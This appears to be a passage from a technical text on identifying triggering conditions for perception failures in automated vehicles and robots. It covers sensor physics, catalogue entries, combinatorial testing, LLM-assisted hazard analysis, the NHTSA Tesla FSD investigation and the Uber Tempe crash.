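If the detector misses 5% of all vehicles but 20% of heavily hidden ones, misses are four times as common under that condition as overall, and the PPMI is 2. A PPMI of 0 means misses are no more common under the condition than overall.

Next, a statistical test picks out scenes for experts to study. It uses p-values, which give the probability of a result at least as extreme if the network were right, so a low value suggests that the network explains something poorly. The experts then suggest what else could be responsible. In the thesis, they suggested cars loaded on a trailer and errors in the labels, among other things. Adee added one new condition, traffic density, to the network and ran the analysis again.

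In such data, traffic density may only be a proxy for occlusion, which was already in the network, because cars hide each other in dense traffic. Only a test that changes one and keeps the other constant could separate their effects. Adee lists causality among the method's limitations, along with rare events and the availability of labelled data.

Analysts can look for triggering conditions without a diagram by clustering a model's errors. A neural network converts each image in which the detector failed into a list of numbers, with similar images getting similar lists, and an algorithm groups the images by their lists. A person then looks at each group and names it, for example "cyclists at dusk". The main risk is that the group may exist only because most of the cyclists in the data were recorded at dusk. Analysts should therefore compare it with the cyclists that the detector found, and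 check the name against new images. Because clustering groups images by appearance, it can put failures with unrelated causes in the same group. It also can't find a condition that is missing from the recordings.

### Language models as analysts

A language model can produce a long list of conditions in minutes, but according to Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*, the results of a simple request for hazards are often inconsistently structured and hard to trace.

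The largest comparison with human analysts is *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from 3,000 industrial hazard analyses by certified safety engineers. Nine models, including GPT-5.5, received a driving scenario and had to describe what could go wrong. On a scale from 0 to 1, they scored between 0.68 and 1 for naming the people at risk, but no more than 0.2 for reproducing the engineers' chain of events. The models often left out the curve in the road, the slippery surface or the poor visibility. These omissions are serious because a list of triggering conditions should contain such details.

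The low score may be partly unfair. In one printed example, the engineers described a car on a downhill road colliding with a vehicle 33 m ahead, while the model described a straight road and left out the distance. The scenario as printed included the distance but not the slope, so the model had no information about the slope.

The models were also poor at rating risk. For the overall ISO 26262 safety class, the best score was 0.261, where 1 is perfect and rare classes count as much as common ones. A few fixed rules scored 0.171 and beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Asking the models to write out their reasoning made them more likely to dangerously underrate risk. The share of cases they wrongly rated as needing no special safety requirements rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. All the cases involved one malfunction, unintended acceleration, so the results may not carry over to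 triggering conditions, but they do suggest that people should still rate exposure and severity themselves.

Other studies support the same division of work. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) found that only 19% to 37% of the scenarios that models produced on their own made sense. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found weaknesses in the STPA that ChatGPT and Gemini did on their own. By contrast, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, report high accuracy when they compared models' output on individual STPA tasks with real analyses by engineers and researchers. The narrower tasks probably explain much of the difference.

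The choice of model also matters. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), models from five vendors carried out standard STPA on the same hardware systems, and their thoroughness varied more than threefold. In a separate analysis, the tool examined itself. A fixed program listed 156 possible unsafe commands, and the model marked none as inapplicable. Human experts rejected more than half of the CV-HAZOP entries for stereo vision, so a list with no rejections is suspect.

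Giving a model physical facts seems to help it find hazardous combinations. In *ARGOS*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked up the physical properties of everything mentioned in a household robot's instruction and prompted a model to describe how they might interact. For a robot delivering hot soup near a playing child, the model identified that an emergency stop could itself spill the soup on the child. The method expanded 48 starting scenarios into 365, and both human and AI judges rated it above two simpler ways of prompting. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) also turns such descriptions into layouts for a simulated robot, so testers can at least see whether the robot runs into problems there.

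None of these studies reports how many real triggering conditions a model found that human analysts missed, or vice versa. A team can measure this on its own system by having people and the model make separate lists, then testing the candidates that appear on only one list. The people should finish first, because otherwise they may edit the model's list instead of searching for conditions themselves.

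### What an entry contains

These methods produce candidates in different forms, and a catalogue puts them all in the same format. The first two of the four entries below use conditions from the sweeper trial. All the numbers and versions are invented.

| Field | Sensing gap | Semantic misreading | False task premise | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition and range | Water drops on 20–60% of the lidar cover; obstacle 5–15 m ahead | Pedestrian squatting at the roadside, 5–20 m ahead; daylight, clean lens | Opaque cup with over 50 ml of hot coffee; instruction to turn over the "empty" cup; hand within 30 cm | Car 60–80 m ahead, one third hidden; rain of 5–10 mm/h |
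| Component and version | Lidar obstacle detector 4.2 | Camera pedestrian detector 4.2 | Task planner 2.1 | Car detector 7.0, score threshold 0.5 |
| Insufficiency | Cannot detect through drops; no check for a wet cover | Suspected: few squatting people in the training images | No step that checks the cup | Suspected: few distant cars in rain in the training images |
| Output error | No obstacle reported for 1.5 s or more | Person reported only as a fixed obstacle | Plan tips the cup at once | Correct box discarded for 2 s or more |
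| Hazardous behaviour | Drives into the obstacle | Steers around the person instead of stopping | Pours coffee over the hand | Brakes too late |
| Exposure | 3% of operating hours | Once per 200 km | Unknown | 0.4% of distance driven |
| Severity | Light injury | Severe injury | Burn | Life-threatening injury |
| Evidence | 6 of 10 track runs; 0 of 10 with a dry cover | 4 of 10 track runs; 0 of 10 with the person standing | Analyst's suggestion | 31 cases in recorded drives |
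| Status | Confirmed | Confirmed; repair in 4.3 awaits retest | Potential | Potential |
| Linked tests | L-07, L-08 | P-12, P-13 | T-01 (planned) | D-21 (planned) |

The first two entries are confirmed because the testers also ran the same scene without the condition. Without those comparison runs, six failures out of ten could mean the detector is generally unreliable. Retraining the pedestrian detector returns the second entry to "potential" until somebody repeats the tests.

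Published catalogues are rare. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues, 2023) shows part of a catalogue for a robot that brakes when its lidars detect an obstacle. One entry is heavy snow, with visibility under 0.5 km and more than 5 mm of precipitation an hour. The entry lists the cause (snow shortens the lidar's range), the result (a collision), a severity, an exposure and a remedy (adding radar).

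The entry's numbers make it testable, but they look like weather forecasting categories. Visibility of 400 m meets the condition but may not cause a problem, because the researchers' formula gives the robot a stopping distance of about 40 m from 50 km/h. A better range would start where the lidar's reach in snow falls below the robot's stopping distance.

A bad catalogue looks more like this:

| Triggering condition | Effect | Status |
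|---|---|---|
| Detector confidence too low | Car missed | Tested |
| Bad weather | Perception degraded | OK |
| Planner made a wrong assumption | Spill | Fixed |

The first and third entries list symptoms as causes, so nobody could set up a test from them. "Bad weather" covers everything from drizzle to a blizzard, so someone could mark it "OK" after testing only in drizzle. No entry names a version, so "Fixed" may refer to a model that the company replaced a year ago. The first mistake also appears in careful studies. Becker and colleagues list the camera's inability to detect wind or black ice as a trigger, but that is a limitation of the camera, and the triggering condition is the crosswind or the ice.

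### How finely to divide conditions

A catalogue entry should be narrow enough that one test result holds for every case it covers. *When and How Severely* (2026), a study of driving models that also process language, measured how much sensor noise the models tolerated in six scenarios. A single limit for all six was stricter than necessary in four, so a single entry for "sensor noise" would have restricted the car needlessly in those four. Applying a result from an easy scenario to a hard one is more dangerous, because it can hide a failure. Patel and Jung reviewed earlier work on performance targets and found none that examined whether a target met under one condition also holds under another.

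Dividing conditions too finely leaves too little data for each. Five kinds of light, four of rain and six distances make 120 combinations, so 10,000 recorded approaches would average only about 83 per combination, with far fewer for the rare ones. A sensible rule is to split an entry only when the error rate, the hazardous behaviour or the repair differs between its parts.

### Recording and testing combinations

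Expósito Jiménez and colleagues begin by adding one condition at a time to an otherwise ideal scene, which makes the cause of any failure easy to identify. This misses triggers that need two or three conditions together, but testing every combination soon becomes impossible. Pairwise coverage is a compromise in which every value of each factor appears at least once with every value of every other factor.

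Four factors with three values each have 3⁴ = 81 combinations. Nine tests are enough to cover all the pairs:

| Test | Light | Camera lens | Pedestrian | Hidden part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Midday | Clean | Standing | None |
| 2 | Midday | Water drops | Squatting | Legs |
| 3 | Midday | Leaf | Sitting | Torso |
| 4 | Low sun | Clean | Squatting | Torso |
| 5 | Low sun | Water drops | Sitting | None |
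| 6 | Low sun | Leaf | Standing | Legs |
| 7 | Streetlamp | Clean | Sitting | Legs |
| 8 | Streetlamp | Water drops | Standing | Torso |
| 9 | Streetlamp | Leaf | Squatting | None |

Four factors with three values each form six pairs of factors, and each pair has nine combinations of values, making 54 in total. Each test covers six of these, so at least nine tests are needed. The reduction in tests, compared with testing every full combination, grows quickly with more factors. Thirteen factors with three values each have 1,594,323 full combinations, but 15 tests can cover all their pairs of values.

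However, many triggers involve more than two conditions. The four factors have 108 combinations of three values, and the nine tests include only 36 of them. They would miss a failure that requires low sun, water drops and a squatting pedestrian, because no test includes all three. Covering every combination of three takes 27 tests, which is still a third of the full 81. Each combination also appears in only one test, so one that causes a failure half the time has an even chance of going undetected. Testers should repeat the runs and add by hand any combination that an expert has reason to suspect.

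When a combination of conditions causes a failure, testers should rerun the test without each condition in turn. If removing any one of them prevents the failure, all the conditions belong in the entry. If the failure still occurs without water drops, for example, the entry should leave them out.

### Ranking entries and deciding when to stop

Most teams rank entries by classes of severity and exposure, which are too coarse for close decisions. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues give heavy snow a severity of 2 and an exposure of 1, and heavy fog a severity of 1 and an exposure of 2. Both total 3, although the snow could lead to a collision with an obstacle and the fog to unnecessary braking.

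Where there are data, it is better to estimate how often the hazardous behaviour would occur:

rate per trip = share of trips with the condition × chance of the hazardous behaviour when it is present

Suppose light rain occurs on one trip in 10 and causes a dangerous miss on one in 10,000 of those trips, or one in 100,000 trips overall. Suppose also that the vehicle encounters a person lying on the road on one trip in 10,000 and the detector misses half of them, so a dangerous miss occurs on one trip in 20,000. The rarer condition causes five times as many dangerous misses, but ranking by exposure alone would put it last.

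Severity depends on how long the error lasts and when it occurs, as in the braking example, and an average error can be misleading here too. *When and How Severely* points out that two disturbances can cause the same average deviation from the planned path while the failures from one are concentrated in the most severe classes. Entries with an unknown exposure should be near the top of the list for investigation, since a blank field would otherwise make them look harmless. It also helps to group entries by insufficiency before ranking them, because six moderately dangerous conditions with one shared repair, like those of the sweeper, may deserve attention before a single worse one.

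The search for candidates has no natural end. The CV-HAZOP list had grown to over 1,000 entries by the time of a later thesis, *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*. Becker and colleagues interviewed industry experts, who agreed that nobody is likely to find every unknown hazardous scenario. A team can reasonably stop listing and start testing when it has worked through every part of the perception chain and every unsafe command, has tried at least one data-based method, and finds that new sessions produce only variations on existing entries. Estimating how many conditions are missing requires test or driving data. The team should reopen the list whenever the model, sensors or operational design domain changes.

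## Conditions that defeat the sensors

Water drops on a lidar cover, the first entry in the example catalogue, block the signal just before it reaches the sensor. Other conditions weaken the signal earlier, at the light source, on the object's surface or in the air. The fix depends largely on where the loss happens, and may be a wiper, another kind of sensor, more training data or a lower speed.

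### How the signal reaches the detector

A camera needs an external light source, such as the sun or headlights. Objects reflect part of that light through the air and the lens onto the image sensor. An image processor turns the pixel values into a picture, which the detector searches for objects.

In the dark, few photons reach the camera, so random noise makes up more of each pixel's value. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves. When the sun is low, stray light spreads across the lens, especially a dirty one, and washes out the picture. Where this light is strong enough, pixels reach their maximum value and the differences between them disappear. Raindrops on the lens bend the light, and mud blocks it.

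Fog scatters light out of the path between object and lens and scatters other light into it, so contrast falls with distance d as exp(−σd), where the extinction coefficient σ is higher in thicker fog. Visibility is the distance at which 2% of the contrast remains, or 3.912 ÷ σ. When visibility is 100 m, an object 50 m away keeps about 14% of its contrast.

A lidar supplies its own light, so it works in the dark. But its light has to cross the fog twice, and only 2% of the usual return from 50 m gets through the same fog. The return also depends on the surface and spreads out on its way back:

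strength of return ∝ reflectivity × exp(−2σr) ÷ r²

Suppose a lidar can just detect a surface that reflects 10% of the light at 200 m in clear air. In fog with 100 m visibility, it can detect that surface only to about 41 m, which is roughly the stopping distance from 50 km/h in the catalogue entry for heavy snow. A surface that reflects 80% remains detectable to 58 m, which is 1.4 times the range of the darker surface, compared with 2.8 times in clear air. This estimate is optimistic because it ignores light reflected back by the fog, which can create false points. Shiny surfaces such as a wet road can also deflect the pulse away from the sensor, and pulses from other lidars can add false points.

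Radar uses radio waves a few millimetres long, which pass through fog with little loss. Heavy rain of 25 mm an hour weakens them by roughly 10 decibels per kilometre. Over the 200 m round trip to a target 100 m away, the signal loses about 2 decibels, or more than a third of its power. Radar returns weaken with the fourth power of distance, so a target that was just detectable at 100 m in dry air is still detectable at about 90 m in this rain.

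Reflections are a bigger problem for radar. A signal may bounce off a guard rail or tunnel wall on its way to or from a car (multipath reflection). The radar calculates the car's position from the signal's delay and direction of arrival, so it also reports a ghost car behind the rail or wall. Water or dirt on the radar's cover also weakens the signal.

The camera, lidar and radar all capture less detail at greater distances. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* gives the specifications of the sensors used for Boreas, a public set of driving recordings. By these specifications, a pedestrian 1.7 m tall and 0.5 m wide would cover about 7 by 24 pixels in the camera image at 100 m. The lidar would return about 14 points from the pedestrian, compared with 350 at 20 m. The radar measures distance to within 6 cm, but its beams are 0.9 degrees apart, which is 1.6 m at 100 m, so it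 could not reliably separate the pedestrian from a parked car right beside them.

### No signal, a weak signal or an unfamiliar one

A missed pedestrian can have three quite different explanations, and each calls for a different remedy:

| Case | Example | Raw data at the pedestrian's position | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signal never arrives | The sun has saturated the pixels | Same as without the pedestrian | Another kind of sensor or viewpoint, a clean lens, lower speed |
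| The signal arrives degraded | Fog has removed most of the contrast | A weak trace | A better sensor, combining several frames, training on degraded data, lower speed |
| The signal is adequate but unlike the training data | The pedestrian wears a bulky costume in clear daylight | A clear trace | More varied training data |

Testers can tell the first case from the second by recording the same scene with and without the pedestrian, under the same condition. If the two recordings differ at the pedestrian's position by no more than the usual noise, the sensor has delivered nothing useful. If they differ by more, some information arrived. Testers should compare the sensor's raw output rather than judge the finished picture by eye, because the image processor may have removed a faint trace.

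Next, testers can replace the costumed pedestrian with an ordinary one in the same fog and at the same distance. If the detector finds the ordinary pedestrian, the costume contributed to the miss. If it misses both, testers can retrain it with recordings of similar quality. If it then does better on new recordings, the old training was at least part of the problem. A failure to improve proves little, because the new training data may also have been inadequate.

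Bad weather often produces all three cases at once. On a snowy street, slush may cover a kerb completely, falling snow weakens the lidar's returns, and the white road looks unlike the roads in a training set recorded in summer. Retraining could help with the street's appearance and perhaps with the weak returns, but not with the buried kerb.

### Telling a broken sensor from bad weather

The root-cause taxonomy in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults* has five categories: hardware, environment, calibration, software, and "synergistic", which covers combinations of the other four. Hardware failures count as faults under ISO 26262, and calibration and software problems generally do too. The software category covers only the sensor's own software, such as the code that timestamps a lidar scan. Errors by the learned detector are outside the taxonomy.

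The symptom alone often does not reveal the category. The taxonomy's accompanying toolkit models the failure of a fraction f of a radar's antenna elements as a loss of −20 log₁₀(1 − f) decibels. If a fifth of the elements fail, the loss is 1.9 decibels, almost the same as the loss heavy rain causes for a target 100 m away.

More than one measurement can distinguish rain from the antenna failure. Signal loss from rain grows with distance and ends when the rain stops, whereas the antenna failure weakens near and far returns by the same amount and persists on a dry day. A similar check works for a camera, because a dead pixel stays in the same place in every picture while a raindrop eventually runs or dries. Gradual faults are harder to recognise. A lidar with an ageing laser loses range slowly, and its owner may not notice until fog uses up the remaining margin.

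That last case is a combination, and the taxonomy lists others. An unbalanced lidar scanner in fog may produce intermittent blind spots. Heat may bend a radar's housing enough to turn its beam, so that ghost targets appear only at some temperatures. These combinations could get past checks designed for single faults, because they may look like ordinary variation in the scene. The researchers derived them by combining single faults from the other categories, so in the catalogue they would start as potential triggering conditions.

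The taxonomy's review of earlier work also found that most models for diagnosing sensor faults are trained on data dominated by bad weather, with few real hardware or software faults. A model trained this way could mistake a failing sensor for fog, and the vehicle might then wait for the weather to clear when it needed repair.

### What synthetic bad weather can reproduce

The toolkit contains 94 routines that alter recorded data: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. Of these, 34 imitate environmental conditions and 9 imitate combinations. Most effects come in four levels, from mild to extreme. A tester can apply an effect to a chosen run of consecutive frames, and the toolkit labels each frame with the fault and its severity.

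This control over duration lets testers check a limit like the 1.97 seconds in the braking example, which is about 20 frames from the Boreas camera. They could add fog for 15, 20 and 25 frames and see whether the detector's misses last as long as the limit.

The published examples show how each category changes the images and scans, but they do not measure how much accuracy a detector loses. The four severity levels are also only partly based on physics, and some rest on judgement alone. For lidar, the toolkit weakens returns by exp(−2σr) and deletes those from beyond the visibility distance. With visibility at 100 m, it could leave weakened points from a dark object at 80 m, although the lidar in the earlier calculation would have lost that object at 41 m. The researchers say that they use the visibility formula to set severity, not to model the lidar's range.

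Researchers have commonly used synthetic weather to compare detectors. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults* reviews a benchmark by Dong and colleagues that tests 3D object detectors under 27 synthetic corruptions, including weather, sensor noise and misalignment. But a drop in accuracy under synthetic fog measures only the response to the programmed changes. Real fog also wets the road, leaves droplets on the lens and makes other drivers slow down and switch on their lights, so the synthetic test could overstate or understate the danger.

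Boreas also contains recordings made in real bad weather, so testers could use it to check whether synthetic rain causes the same misses as real rain. They could add synthetic rain to a dry recording, run the same detector on that and on a recording made in real rain, and compare the misses by type of object and distance. Equal average accuracy wouldn't be enough, because a detector might miss distant pedestrians in real rain and nearby cars in synthetic rain, with the same total. Unless the patterns match, a synthetic result can justify investigating a condition, but testers can't use it to estimate how often that condition will cause a miss.

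### The pedestrian whom no sensor can detect

A better sensor would not necessarily help the car detect the pedestrian between parked vehicles. Light and laser pulses do not pass through a van, so the car cannot reliably detect the person until they step out. Nolte and colleagues therefore start their analysis with the car's behaviour and set the safety goal of preventing collisions with vulnerable road users.

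They look for a cause only after this, and find that a gap in the car's specification prevents it from correctly predicting how hidden pedestrians will behave. They extend an existing industry requirement, "responding to vulnerable road users", to people the car cannot yet detect.

The case is hypothetical and does not include a safe speed, but a rough calculation shows what the requirement would involve. Suppose the pedestrian becomes visible 10 m ahead, the car takes half a second to react, and it can brake at 8 m/s². It can then stop in time from speeds up to about 33 km/h. From 50 km/h it would need 19 m. An engineer who recorded this case as "camera missed pedestrian" might spend months trying to improve a detector that had worked correctly.

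For the same reason, Nolte and colleagues want hidden areas labelled in the training data. Ordinary labels put a box around each visible object. An empty stretch of pavement has no box, and neither does a stretch hidden behind a van, so training only on boxes does not teach a model to treat the two differently. The planner also needs a rule, or examples of careful driving, that connects hidden areas with lower speeds, because labelling those areas does not by itself slow the car.

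### When combining sensors helps

Combining sensors, or sensor fusion, works best when a condition that weakens one sensor leaves another largely unaffected. The table gives typical effects, which vary between products:

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | Strong | Slight | None |
| Darkness | Strong | None | None |
| Dense fog | Strong | Strong | Slight |
| Surface that absorbs laser light | Slight | Strong | Slight |
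| Guard rails and tunnel walls | Slight | Slight | Ghost objects |
| Mud or ice on the covers | Strong | Strong | Moderate to strong |
| Van in front of a pedestrian | Complete | Complete | Usually complete |

Lidar therefore complements a camera well at night but poorly in fog. Radar works in both conditions, though its coarse angular resolution limits how well it can pick out a pedestrian beside a parked car. The last two rows are common causes, meaning conditions that can defeat all three sensors at once. Mounting the sensors in different places helps more against mud than against a van, because the van may block the view from every position on the car's front.

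Even a rare condition that defeats two sensors at once can greatly increase how often they fail together. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss a stopped car in 5% of approaches. If the misses are independent, both sensors fail in 0.25% of approaches. Now suppose fog defeats both in 1% of approaches, and their remaining misses are independent. Each sensor still fails in 5% of approaches overall, but both fail together in about 1.2%, nearly five times as often. Testing each sensor alone would not reveal this difference, so testers have to count joint failures under each condition.

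Fusion also needs a rule, written or learned, for when the sensors disagree. A car that brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle will brake for radar ghosts, but if it brakes only when both agree, fog on the camera can make it ignore an obstacle that the radar has correctly detected. Fusion depends on calibration too. If the lidar has turned by one degree relative to the camera, its points at 50 m are almost 0.9 m out of place, which is enough to match a pedestrian's points with the wrong part of the image.

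Successful sensor fusion can hide the loss of one sensor. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults*, fusion methods that tolerate degraded inputs do not by themselves identify which sensor is at fault. The car may keep driving normally without its safety margin. A separate diagnosis system can compare the sensors, but it needs a reliable reference. A method by Jin and colleagues assumes the radar is fault-free and checks the camera and lidar against it. This assumption is reasonable in fog on an open road, but less so in a tunnel with many radar reflections.

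The toolkit handles camera, lidar and radar data separately, so it does not automatically create a common cause that affects all three. To simulate one bank of fog, a tester has to give each sensor matching times and densities. "Moderate" fog may not mean the same density for a camera as for a lidar.

### Detecting degradation: the Tesla investigation

If no other sensor can supply the missing information, the system has to detect that its view is inadequate. This is hard because a detector may give the same output for an empty road as for a road where fog hides a car. The evidence has to come from the image itself, for example low contrast, saturated pixels or lane markings that fade out too early.

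The US regulator NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system that a human must supervise, detects camera degradation well enough. FSD relies only on cameras. Tesla began moving away from combining cameras with radar in mid-2021, and introduced a system to detect when the cameras are degraded.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), in October 2024 after reports of four crashes. It described the problem broadly, as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. In its closing summary of that stage (2026), NHTSA reported nine crashes, one of them fatal, and focused on the narrower question of whether the system detects its own degraded state and warns the driver appropriately.

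In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla started work on an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023 to NHTSA. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, but nine crashes are too few to estimate how well the update works. Tesla also described limits in its data and labelling that NHTSA thought could have led to under-reporting, so the true number of crashes may be higher.

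On 18 March 2026 NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. In its opening summary (2026), NHTSA raises concerns about the updated detection system as well as the original and adds six recent incidents for study. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes an engineering analysis as the step that typically precedes a recall. It also reports the failure to warn drivers as an NHTSA finding, but NHTSA writes only that the data "raise concerns" and still calls the defect "alleged".

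Tesla said in April 2025 that a method it calls "direct photon-counting" eliminates degradation from glare. Whether this is plausible depends on where the information is lost. Working from the sensor's raw counts can recover any faint differences that the image processor discards, but not detail in a pixel that has reached its maximum or light that fog has scattered away. Comparing raw data recorded with and without an object would distinguish these cases.

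A useful warning also has to come early. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and its driver takes three seconds to look up and start braking. The car covers 90 m before braking starts and another 56 m while braking at 8 m/s², a total of 146 m. If fog limits visibility to 100 m, a warning issued only when the system stops detecting a particular car comes too late. The system has to warn about the fog, or slow down for it, before any obstacle appears.

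NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, appears to be the agency's most recent document on the case. It gave Tesla until 12 August to reply. When the letter was sent, the engineering analysis was still open and NHTSA had not ordered a recall. NHTSA asked which conditions the system recognises and drives through, which make it hand over to the driver, and which it cannot recognise. It also asked how long the system takes to recognise an obscuring condition after the condition first comes into view, and how long after detection it issues any alert. NHTSA also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

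Other requests concern the classifier that recognises poor visibility. Tesla must give the number of training and test examples with fog, glare and dust, the alert thresholds, and the counts of correct and incorrect alerts. NHTSA asks separately about changes that reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and about any missed detections that resulted. A higher alert threshold, for instance, would reduce false alarms but could also delay or suppress a warning that drivers need.

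## Scenes that are seen but misunderstood

In a semantic misreading, the system senses the scene clearly but interprets it wrongly. The recording test for sensing gaps also helps to identify these cases. If the raw data differ clearly with and without the object, and a person can understand the situation from the same data, a better camera is unlikely to help.

### Kinds of misreading

| Kind | Example | What the system gets right | What it gets wrong |
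|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong category | It labels a person pushing a bicycle as a vehicle | Where the object is | What the object is and how it is likely to move |
| Wrong relation or context | It stops for a stop sign printed on a billboard | The sign's shape, colour and wording | The sign is part of an advertisement |
| Wrong meaning for action | It steers around a wet-floor sign and across the wet floor | The sign and its position | The warning covers the floor around the sign |
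| Recognised hazard, no response | It names the phone in the sink when asked, but turns on the tap during a task | The phone and the danger | The next action |

A lorry carrying traffic lights to a building site can cause the same kind of error as the billboard. The detector correctly identifies them as traffic lights, but they don't control any junction, and a car that responds to them may brake on an open road.

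In the case of the phone in the sink, the model can interpret the scene correctly, so the failure is not strictly a misreading. The phone gets wet either way, but the repair is different. More training images of phones in sinks could help a model that doesn't recognise the danger, but they would do little here because this model already does.

### Where misreadings come from

Learned components are most reliable on scenes that resemble their training data. Unfamiliar scenes often consist of common objects in a rare combination. For example, a training set may contain thousands of stop signs and billboards, but hardly any pictures of stop signs on billboards.

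*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how unfamiliar arrangements affect simulated robot arms. One model, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 79.3% of grasping tasks safely when familiar objects were in new positions, but only 1.3% when the objects were turned in ways not included in the training data. Another model, π0.5, dropped from 59.3% to 35.3%. These figures are for whole tasks, so they don't show whether a model failed to recognise where to grip an object or failed to reach it.

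A model may also rely on a cue that usually accompanies the right answer. In ordinary driving footage, a red octagon with the word "STOP" nearly always marks a place to stop. A detector that ignores the pole and the junction will therefore be right almost every time, but it will mistake the stop sign pictured on the billboard for a real one. Cui and colleagues observed something similar in scenes with several objects that looked alike. The robots often picked up the wrong object, but they gripped it stably and hit nothing, so a test that counted only collisions would have passed those runs.

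A classifier with a fixed list of categories has to put everything it detects into one of them, and a person pushing a bicycle partly fits two. The label may switch back and forth from one moment to the next. This does little harm if the rest of the software treats the object as the same thing throughout.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed how the software had interpreted her. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and its lidar 5.2 seconds before, and the system reported no sensor failures.

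The software sorted objects into four categories: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and other. It predicted an object's path from its earlier positions (its tracking history) and from a goal that depended on its category. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, normally had the goal of driving along that lane. Whenever an object's category changed, the software stopped using its tracking history. Objects in the "other" category had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary.

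| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
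| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; emergency recognised |

Both predictions were wrong, because she was walking across the road. The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and a brief correct label might not have helped, because the software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict a crossing only from the measured speed of someone it kept labelling as a pedestrian.

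The software limited braking to 7 m/s² and let it increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second. A rough calculation from the NTSB's speed data gives a stopping distance of about 42 m within those limits. The car was still about 48 m away 2.5 seconds before impact, so a correct prediction at that moment would have let it stop in time. At 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 m remained. The software then suppressed braking for one second, a measure Uber had introduced because of false alarms. The human operator, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, had been looking down for most of the previous six seconds.

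Darkness may help explain why the earlier labels were so unstable, because the car's forward camera shows the woman only from about two seconds before impact. But the lidar was following her position, and a few seconds of those positions would probably have shown that she was moving sideways.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and removed the one-second delay. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber replayed the recorded sensor data through a newer version of the software. This version correctly labelled the pedestrian from 88 m away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. It included other changes, so the replay doesn't show that keeping earlier positions would have been enough by itself.

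In *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a post to a system safety mailing list, PBL argued that hazard identification would surely have shown that the categories were inappropriate. This seems right, because pairing a guide word such as "other than" with an object's label leads an analyst to ask what happens when the label is wrong or changes. A catalogue entry for this crash should also name the discarded history as an insufficiency. An entry covering only people with bicycles would be too narrow, since anything with an unstable label could activate this insufficiency.

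### Recognising a sign without its meaning

A robot can label an object correctly and still miss how that object should affect its next move. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a wet-floor sign. A robot that treats the sign only as an obstacle will steer around it but may drive across the wet floor beside it. Similarly, a robot that treats a stopped school bus only as a large parked vehicle misses what its flashing lights mean to a driver.

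The CORE system gives the camera image to a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. The model writes rules in a fixed format, for example that the area around a wet-floor sign is unsafe. Other software locates the sign in the image and marks the area on a map of the floor. A safety filter then makes the smallest change to the robot's movement that keeps it out of the marked area.

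The researchers tested this in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential area. Some tasks sent the robot too close to a forklift, through a line of traffic cones or onto grass beside a pavement. Each method had 30 safe and 30 unsafe runs:

| Method | Safe tasks completed | Unsafe tasks prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid obstacles only | 100% | 0% |
| Rules written by a language model before the run | 93.3% | 16.6% |
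| CORE | 96.6% | 93.3% |
| Correct rules supplied in advance | 100% | 96.6% |

The zero is unsurprising, because the researchers chose tasks where avoiding obstacles is not enough. The second row is more informative, as it shows that rules written without seeing the place were too general to help except in obvious cases, such as prominent hazard signs.

CORE's failures to understand the context came from recognising a rule too late. The filter can keep a robot out of an area only if the model marks that area before the robot enters it. On a real four-legged robot in a laboratory, CORE succeeded in 13 of 15 safe runs and 13 of 15 unsafe ones. Most of the failures in these runs came from missing an object or marking the wrong place on the map.

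### Recognising a hazard without acting on it

In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether robots recognise when a familiar movement becomes dangerous. They built pairs of scenes, one safe and one dangerous, that require nearly the same movement, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a stovetop. They trained four vision-language-action models on 1,000 demonstrations of ten safe tasks and tested them on those tasks and their dangerous counterparts.

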